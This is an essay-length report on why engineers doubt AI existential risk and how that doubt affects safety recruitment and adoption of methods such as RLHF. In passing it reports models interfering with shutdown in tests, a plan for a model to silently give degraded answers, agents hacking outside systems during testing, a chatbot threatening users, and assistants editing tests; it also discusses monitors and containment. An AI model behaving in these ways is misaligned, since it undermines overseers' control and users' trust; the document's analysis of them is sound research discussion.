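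"A tool without goals" was a fair description of a chatbot in 2022, but companies now sell agents that pursue an objective for hours. The objection is still a good argument against the claim that every capable system will inevitably seek power, because developers choose how to train their systems and what work to give them. The tests do not establish that any current model has lasting aims of its own.

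### "We can switch it off"

Engineers who say this usually mean more than pulling a plug. Narayanan and Kapoor list several protections that other industries already use, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and limiting a program's access to what it needs. Simpler, more reliable systems could also monitor more capable ones. None of these protections requires the AI to share anyone's values.

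Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to reward control. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious, has the best safety record, and has been the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence after a series of problems, and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such protections are valuable for AI of roughly human ability, but doubts they would contain anything much more capable. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Organisations that expect to face hostile spies must also worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The Project concludes that developers of a superintelligent system would need to align it as well as contain it.

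Nobody can test this on a superintelligent system. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review that Bengio chaired, says current systems lack the abilities to cause a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism in laboratory tests, apparently to finish their tasks. Clearer instructions to allow shutdown made the interference less frequent in some models, which suggests those models were weighing conflicting instructions poorly rather than trying to survive.

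People also have to be willing to use the off switch. Suppose a hospital lets one AI system run its rota, pharmacy and patient records. If the system starts behaving strangely on a Friday night, turning it off could kill patients, so the managers may well leave it running until Monday. The switch would be much more useful if the staff could run the hospital without the system.

The two sides nearly agree on this in the joint statement Asterisk published. Both say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current AI control critical systems on its own. Both also say that developers need ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails. The objection is therefore sound for existing systems as long as somebody keeps building and testing those controls, which is a kind of safety research.

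### "Warnings are marketing"

A company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling customers that the product is very powerful. O'Sullivan (2025) complains in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Duncan (2026) gives a software engineer's version of this complaint in *Who Owns the Machines?*, arguing that a handful of companies use the fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. Duncan's main worry about AI is cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure.

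Anthropic gave critics a good example in June 2026 when, whatever its motives, it used a fear about future AI to justify a rule that could have handicapped its competitors. It announced that its Fable 5 model would silently give less effective answers to some questions about AI development, and cited recursive self-improvement as part of the reason. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the justification "pretty science-fiction" and disliked the idea of a model secretly corrupting its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

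However, the objection fails the test as a reason to disbelieve in the danger itself, because it would apply to any warning from any AI company. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm manufacturers do. Duncan argues that a reference check is not an ad hominem, which is fair when the only evidence is somebody's word. But a chief executive's financial interests matter much less when outsiders can examine the argument or repeat the experiment.

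Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes videos in which current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind insisted that their fears were sincere and said that AI companies were doing too little about the danger. A company is unlikely to market itself by having employees call it reckless. Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" is weaker evidence, because companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong. Many academics with no AI product to sell also gave extinction at least a 5 per cent chance in the AI Impacts surveys.

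Sincere people can be wrong, and a company can profit from a sincere fear. An engineer therefore has good reason to ask who would benefit from a proposed rule and to give little weight to dramatic statements without evidence, though neither helps much in deciding how dangerous AI is.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is probably the strongest general case for doubt, because it combines several technical objections into one account of how technology changes the world. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have enormous effects, but over decades and with people remaining in control.

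Their argument starts with the delay between an invention and its effects. After researchers discover a method, developers have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only when they redesigned their buildings and production lines. Similarly, one study found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

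Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual view of intelligence as a scale from mice through humans to superintelligence. They think the important measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained by using tools. They therefore compare AI with groups of people who also have AI, and predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

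They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observations would not remove it.

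By the test, much of this is technical, because it names mechanisms and applies to claims of sudden transformation but not to claims that AI will worsen inequality or surveillance, which Narayanan and Kapoor take very seriously. They also agree in the joint statement that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply.

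Some of the framework is harder to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model should not make people more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of it. This follows from their argument about how slowly society adopts technology, but it also means that almost nothing a model does in a laboratory could prove them wrong. By the time evidence came from the wider world, it might be late to change course.

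The AI Futures Project's main reply is that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without asking their employers. The Project also thinks that three users matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and know how to use them.

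The Project also disputes the category of speculative risk. Someone with perfect foresight would put the chance of nuclear war, like that of an asteroid impact, at either 0 or 100 per cent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter above 40 per cent, so nobody has an objective figure for that either. This argument seems right. The two risks differ in how easily people can get more information about them, but it is unclear why a risk should get less attention because research might tell us more about it.

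Another critic, writing in Prospect (2025), is "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but thinks AI misbehaves in ways that ordinary technology does not. For roughly a day in May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok gave off-topic answers to most questions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but one could say the same of any comforting view, so the objection fails the test in the same way as the claim that warnings are marketing.

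The Hugging Face incident is a more specific problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They write in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. But OpenAI's agents caused harm outside the company while it was still testing them. One hack is far from a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with working agents is already a kind of deployment. But then deployment can begin before customers, regulators or insurers have any say, which removes some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

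Narayanan has since become more explicit about the limits of the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the published version of his July 2026 keynote to practitioners at ICML, he says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In the note on automated research, he wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is where human control could break down, and that it might be a better target for regulation than computing power. He still expects no sudden break when AI can do every individual research task. He and the AI Futures Project still disagree strongly about how likely fully autonomous self-improvement is, but they now agree fairly well on what to watch.

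### Seventy years of forecasts

The hype objection has a long history. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress on it in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill whether AI deserved its funding. Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He concluded that AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised. The Council published the survey, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in a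 review that Lighthill referred to many authors but cited no specific papers. British funding for AI then fell sharply.

Lighthill also raised a good technical objection in the report, which people remember as a verdict on hype. He pointed to the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, it faces a hundred possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one. Researchers eventually got round much of this by training neural networks to recognise which options were worth exploring, which is how AlphaZero plays chess.

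The cuts of the 1970s were part of the first AI winter, when funding and interest in AI collapsed after large promises failed. Another followed in the late 1980s. Companies had spent heavily on "expert systems", programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, and found that they were expensive to maintain and failed when a case didn't fit the rules.

More recent forecasts also failed. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis arrived years later, in limited areas, and mostly from Waymo. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. Prospect reports that he has withdrawn the prediction, and that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models but has 55 per cent more radiologists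 than in 2016.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, applied this kind of doubt to AI safety in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is mainly about timing, and it made some sense when the best AI systems were still learning to label photographs. Stuart Russell later extended the analogy, replying that the world was already spending heavily on moving everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

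In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version in case people used it for spam or fake news. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a model is too dangerous to release.

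In 2023, a letter called for a six-month pause. The companies went on to train much more powerful models, and no catastrophe followed. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one episode every year since then in which safety fears took over public discussion of AI. An engineer who has lived through several of these episodes may reasonably expect the next one to pass as well.

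However, the episodes are failures of different kinds. Simon and Musk predicted that AI would have certain abilities by certain dates, and it didn't. OpenAI said in 2019 that people might misuse a model, and the pause letter asked for time to prepare for risks from more powerful ones. Neither predicted a disaster by a particular date, so the absence of one counts against them only a little. Simon's and Musk's failed predictions cast doubt on claims that AGI is near, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AGI would be safe.

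### When past failures should count

It makes sense to judge a new claim by the record of similar ones, especially when there is little other evidence. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, cites the legal scholar Matthew Tokson's argument that people have a very poor record of predicting technology. But people underestimate technology as well as overestimate it. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025.

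The accuracy of past forecasts also depends on what they predicted. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its effects on society mostly got the direction of change wrong. An engineer could learn from this to trust trends in AI abilities more than stories about their consequences.

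Bayes' theorem shows how to combine a poor record with new evidence. It says that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose an engineer hears that AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks about one in twenty such claims about AI have come true on time, so she starts with odds of 1 to 19, or 5 per cent. AI then solves a famous mathematical problem. She thinks there was an 80 per cent chance of this happening by now if AGI is that close, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds become 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent.

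Past hype should affect her starting estimate and can also affect the likelihood ratio. If the evidence had been a company's carefully chosen demonstration, she might think there was a 40 per cent chance of seeing it even if AGI were far away. The ratio would then be only 2, and her estimate would rise from 5 per cent to just under 10. A computer-checked proof deserves more weight than such a demonstration because a company cannot make a false theorem pass by choosing its best example.

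Several pieces of evidence can overcome strong initial doubt, but only if they are reasonably independent. If the engineer later saw AI do well at open-ended research, and that evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, her estimate would rise from 30 to about 63 per cent. Another mathematical proof would raise it much less, because she already knows that AI is good at mathematics. A colleague who started at one in 200 and accepted both of the larger ratios would end at about 14 per cent, so the two would still disagree, but neither could fairly dismiss the subject.

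Reasoning from past failures goes wrong when someone starts every new claim at the same probability and never adjusts it for the evidence about that claim. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic unlikely because most alarming predictions fail, although cases were already growing exponentially. The Project admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. The pandemic was different because people could see the case numbers rising.

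### Whether memories of hype cause the doubt

Some evidence fits the idea that engineers doubt AI risk because they remember earlier failed promises, but people often cite history to support a view they already hold for other reasons. Newport and Sinha both point to earlier rounds of the same talk, and a researcher writing in New Scientist in 2023 gave past cycles of hype as one reason for experts' silence. In the University College London survey, researchers who did not think AGI inevitable were also much more likely to name hype as their main worry.

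If personal memories of past hype caused the doubt, researchers who worked through an AI winter should be more sceptical than younger colleagues in the same subfield. No published study seems to have made this comparison. Even if older researchers were more sceptical, their memories might not be the reason, because they also trained on different methods and have less need to follow fashion.

Personal memory of the AI winters cannot explain much of the doubt in recent surveys. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had spent five years in their main area of AI, and the last winter ended in the 1990s. Younger researchers may have heard the stories from their supervisors, or they may remember the self-driving forecasts and GPT-2. The link between past hype and present doubt is therefore an inference. A survey could test it by asking researchers when they entered the field and which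 failed predictions they remember, then reminding some of them of those failures before asking about AI risk.

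## Effects on recruitment

Doubt about AI safety affects recruitment only if it keeps out people who would otherwise have moved into the field. To move, a practitioner has to hear the argument, accept it, find a problem that suits their skills, apply for a post and get one. Some evidence exists about each step, but it comes from different groups of people at different times, and nobody seems to have followed the same practitioners through every step.

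### After Gates's interviews

Five to six months after the interviews of early 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to ask whether the interviews had affected them. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to do something new at work.

Gates did not count job changes, and it is hard to know what the new actions were, since someone who started a side project and someone who moved into alignment full-time would both have answered yes. Fifteen per cent is still a lot for one conversation of an hour or less, but there was no comparison group, and the respondents were unusually friendly and may have wanted to give an encouraging answer.

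Gates also asked 55 of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 35 said no. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought AGI would never arrive, so many of the 35 probably said no for reasons other than dismissing the danger.

Gates suspects that they heard a more practical question about whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. Those who were interested mostly wanted a specific technical problem. A computer vision researcher with two doctoral students and a grant to finish can't do much with the warning that AI might one day seek power, but might be able to test whether a vision model hides what it has learned.

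Stated interest in alignment research did not predict action. None of the 12 people who did something new had expressed such interest in the interview, though this could easily be chance. If each of the 13 interested people had a 15 per cent chance of acting, there was about a one in eight chance that none of them would.

Other predictors were not much better. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both of Gates's arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who rejected them had fewer highly cited papers on average. Gates tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some are probably flukes. If the correlation with university rank is real, it is evidence against the idea that only people on the margins of machine learning take the arguments seriously. Age made little difference. People who expected AGI sooner were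 more interested in alignment research.

The best predictor of whether an interview had an effect months later was whether the person said during it that they had changed their mind. Saying so correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect, and nobody who said they had not changed their mind reported a new action. Gates acknowledges that this is partly circular, since the same person is judging the same conversation twice. Neither expecting AGI early nor agreeing with the arguments predicted a lasting effect.

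### What researchers preferred to read

Few people can spend an hour with an interviewer, so most will read the argument or watch it on video. In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to rate several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* reports the results.

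The respondents' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an article by another machine learning researcher, Sam Bowman, came next. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, although both are popular among effective altruists. The respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

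Commenters pointed out that people can like an article without being persuaded by it, so an article on an unrelated topic could have won. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so respondents could agree with all of it and carry on as before. One commenter guessed that Gates's talk would do more, because viewers would at least learn that alignment was a real subfield. Gates replied that nobody had data on this. Field's later reading experiment measured changes of opinion, but no text clearly worked better than the others.

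Respondents may also have judged proposals by who wrote them. Another commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, since the same sentence may seem insightful from a famous researcher but speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that the money or access to test it would be available.

People disagreed more sharply about whether to start with uncontroversial material and let readers work their way towards existential risk. One commenter was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they are convincing rather than because they are true. The approach also carries a practical risk, since an engineer who joins a robustness project and only later learns that its organisers wanted to talk about extinction may feel tricked.

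### Arkose

A non-profit called Arkose tried to turn this kind of conversation into a recruitment service. It emailed between 200 and 500 machine learning professionals a week, many of whom had published at the main conferences, and offered them a call. About 2.3 per cent responded. On the calls, which lasted 37 minutes on average, Arkose's staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, suggested research directions related to the person's expertise, and discussed jobs and funding. They could also introduce people to 41 experienced advisers.

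Arkose held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52 per cent who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78 per cent said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41 per cent of everyone who had a call. About 114 people set goals for Arkose to check on later, but the two groups presumably overlap, so the second figure is probably not independent support.

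"Accelerated" is also a modest claim. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Arkose said bringing forward a professor's involvement by one to three months would be a great outcome, so some of these people might have entered the field anyway, a little later. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes, Arkose cited privacy and shared only a chart of what people reported doing six months after their call.

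Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. It had asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would have paid for a year of work and between 300 and 800 calls. Several funders said it was close to meeting their standard, but most gave little or no explanation for turning it down. Arkose guessed that the funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off.

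The closure is therefore weak evidence that the method failed. Arkose could have tested the method by randomly dividing the people who asked for a call into two groups, making one group wait a year, and comparing how many in each had started safety work by then.

### Applicants and places

Training programmes are a more common way into the field. The best documented is MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each intake. It received 878 completed applications for its seventh intake and 2,210 for its tenth, in the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). After removing duplicates, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for the tenth intake:

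| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Progressed to a test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

*The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in the summer of 2022 to 4.3 per cent in the summer of 2025. MATS is not limited by a shortage of interest, since more than four people reached the test and interview stage for every offer in 2026.

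The 2026 applicants to MATS may not be practitioners, since the programme accepts students and policy specialists as well as engineers. Over a quarter had applied before. About three-quarters (1,683) chose the empirical track, which involves running experiments, and 687 chose theory; people could choose more than one. A programme could have many more qualified students than places while safety teams still struggled to find experienced engineers.

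Selection may also filter out doubters. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), mentors later ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The formula for the empirical track did not include the score, so applicants who gave the expected answer may have been better prepared in other ways. The link between score and ranking was also weaker among applicants who reached the mentors' stage.

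MATS wants applicants to share some agreement about the danger of AI. It tells them that it looks for people who are "genuinely committed" to the work and already know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm. That makes sense for a charity that aims to reduce catastrophic risk. But a practitioner who thinks extinction unlikely and would happily spend a year studying reward hacking might not apply, or might apply and do badly.

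Outsiders have other disadvantages. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* (2026) reports that applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were 12.4 percentage points more likely to be ranked by a mentor, while references from most other industries were associated with worse results. Returning applicants also did better than newcomers (15.2 against 6.2 per cent). An engineer at an insurance company applying for the first time with a reference from her manager has neither advantage. These differences do not prove that mentors undervalue industry experience, because people with safety references have often already done safety research.

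Most of those who get in seem to stay. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. BlueDot Impact, which runs shorter courses with far more students, says that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Neither figure shows how many would have found such work without the programme. Follow-up surveys can also overstate a programme's success. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer a survey it ran in 2025.

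### The skills that safety teams lack

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical AI safety. They said there were plenty of talented junior people but too few senior people to supervise them. Many organisations therefore hire only people who can work almost independently from the start, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust.

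The interviewees also wanted engineering skills that short research projects seldom teach. New staff need to find their way around a large production codebase (the software a company's products run on) and coordinate changes with other teams. They need to judge when quick, rough code will do and when code has to last for years. An engineer who has maintained a search engine for ten years may have all these skills without having read a paper on alignment.

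AI has made engineering experience more valuable. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that someone else has to rewrite later. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If they are right, the field will depend more on experienced practitioners, the group Arkose was trying to reach, and less on the students who fill most training programmes.

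Frontier companies often hire from within for jobs that involve turning a safety method into part of a working product, for example by reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. They prefer engineers who already know their systems. Recruitment for this work therefore depends on whether existing engineers are willing to switch teams, which a training programme for outsiders can do little to change.

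Some of the jobs hardly require a view on AI risk. An engineer can protect a model from theft, for example, without believing in instrumental convergence. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Of 645 vacancies at AI companies, 48.7 per cent called for information security, 39.2 per cent for software engineering and 37.1 per cent for research. The board leaves out many jobs, especially senior ones, but the order still suggests strong demand for skills other than research.

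### Barriers other than doubt

Refusing a safety job is usually weak evidence of what a person thinks of AI risk, because the offer is seldom for a permanent job in the same city, at the same salary, with equally good prospects. Anyone who accepted such an offer must have been held back by something other than doubt, while anyone who still refused might well be a doubter or might just like their present work.

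Pay is the most obvious difference. MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month for its ten-week autumn programme, plus housing, meals and travel. This is generous for a student, but an experienced engineer at a large technology company would usually take a substantial pay cut. She might also have to resign to attend, with no job arranged for afterwards. Safety jobs at frontier companies pay far better, so money is mainly a barrier to joining fellowships, non-profits and universities.

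Applying takes time as well. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on material for particular mentors, and did not get an offer. A student can find this time more easily than a parent with a full-time job.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists visas, location, funding and timing as reasons for rejection that have nothing to do with talent. MATS will pay for an American exchange visa but can't guarantee that a consulate will issue one. Its autumn fellows also had to move to Berkeley or London. An engineer in Bangalore might accept the whole argument for existential risk and still have no realistic way to attend.

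Academics also have to consider what conferences will publish. A professor can add one safety project at little risk, as some of Gates's interviewees may have done, but a doctoral student who abandons a promising thesis for a conceptual problem could finish with nothing to show an employer. The growth of experimental safety research at the main conferences has probably lowered this barrier more than any change in the arguments for safety work.

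Nobody has measured how much each of these barriers matters compared with doubt. Doubt probably matters most at the beginning, when people are deciding whether to open Arkose's email or read about the subject. Once people are applying, the shortage of places and supervisors seems to matter more. MATS's figures leave out people who never apply because they regard the whole subject as science fiction.

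### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

The events of autumn 2026 brought the argument to far more people than any outreach programme had. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon asked other staff to rethink their work when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His resignation post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had reached about a million in two days.

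Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said there was no longer anything to gain from raising the company's value. This makes it harder to suspect that Coxon's warnings are marketing. The timing also shows why others might stay, since an engineer who expects a large payment in two months has a strong reason to wait, however worried she is.

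Many people at the companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Zeteo collected replies from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

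Several of these people already worked on safety, so their replies show little about whether practitioners had changed their minds. People could also agree with Coxon without leaving as he did. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, but his employer cannot offer him that choice. Someone can be frightened of the technology and still think they do more good, or at least no harm, by staying.

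On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio went further in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The effect of such advice on the field is hard to predict. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to a non-profit doesn't add to the number of safety researchers, and the move could leave the company with fewer people who will object to a dangerous release. People who leave also give up implementation work, which exists only inside the companies. But the move could give the non-profit one of the senior supervisors it lacks. Leike resigned and then took a job at Anthropic, so people who leave one frontier company in protest don't always leave them all.

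The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also reports that the researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

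Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an outside evaluator, had been conducted, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information was shared and what the rules were. But applicants' uncertainty may be enough to affect recruitment. An engineer thinking of joining a safety team at OpenAI now has to consider whether she could be fired for raising a concern with an outside evaluator.

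There seem to be no published figures on whether these events drew practitioners into safety work or put them off. They could have done either, or both if more people wanted to work on safety but fewer wanted to do it at OpenAI. View counts don't show how many viewers build machine learning systems or what those viewers did next.

The record number of MATS applications came before all this, since the summer 2026 fellows had already applied and the deadline for the autumn programme was 7 June. A jump in the following intake would be some evidence of an effect, but applications were already rising, and AI's advances that autumn gave people other reasons to worry. Programmes and employers could learn more by asking applicants what job they were leaving and when they first thought of leaving it. They would also need to hear from engineers who looked at a vacancy and decided not to apply.

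## Effects on what engineers adopt

Most engineers will never take a safety job, but many already use something that safety researchers developed. Using a method requires much less agreement with those researchers than changing careers does. An engineer can choose reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it makes a chatbot more helpful, without having an opinion on the danger that led people to work on it.

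### How RLHF works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. The team of six worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. They wanted to train systems on goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as cleaning a table, and they connected this difficulty to Bostrom's and Russell's fears about misaligned AI.

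RLHF replaces the formula with people's choices. In the 2017 experiments, agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots through three processes that ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward for the first process.

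The reward predictor scores each moment of a clip. If the scores for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, the prediction is about 73 per cent. If people keep choosing the second clip, training changes the scores until the prediction matches their choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

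The predictor is necessary because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could watch it all. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. For a chatbot, raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

### Why it spread

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post from early 2023, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Because their objection was about cost, an experiment could test it.

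OpenAI's safety researchers then applied the method to language models. In their 2022 InstructGPT research, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave companies a reason to adopt the method even if they did not care about alignment.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to the success of ChatGPT later that year. One critic in the comments on Christiano's post called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier to use, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft seemed to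 have trained Sydney without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess, and the critic considered the result commercially unviable.

The critic objected that if RLHF made chatbots profitable, it also drew money into AI and left less time to solve the harder safety problems. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought eight to sixteen weeks was more likely. Both had little evidence for their estimates, but the worry applies to any safety method that spreads because it improves the product.

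### Whether alignment is part of capability

Some practitioners argue from cases like this that alignment is part of capability. A chatbot that lies to its users is a bad chatbot, so companies have to align their models to sell them. On this view, safety researchers are wrong to extrapolate AI's abilities decades ahead while assuming that safety methods will stay the same.

Commercial pressure works well against faults that annoy customers. A coding assistant that edits the tests instead of fixing the program is useless to customers, and its maker will lose business unless it corrects the fault. Engineers who dismiss ambitious safety proposals may therefore spend much of their week on alignment without calling it that.

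The usual reply is that commercial demand rewards only the safety that users notice. Users notice an insult, but they may not notice a wrong answer on a subject they know little about, and they can't tell that a model would behave differently if it controlled a power grid. Some harms also fall on people who aren't customers. For example, a user may be satisfied with an agent that finished a task by breaking into another company's computers.

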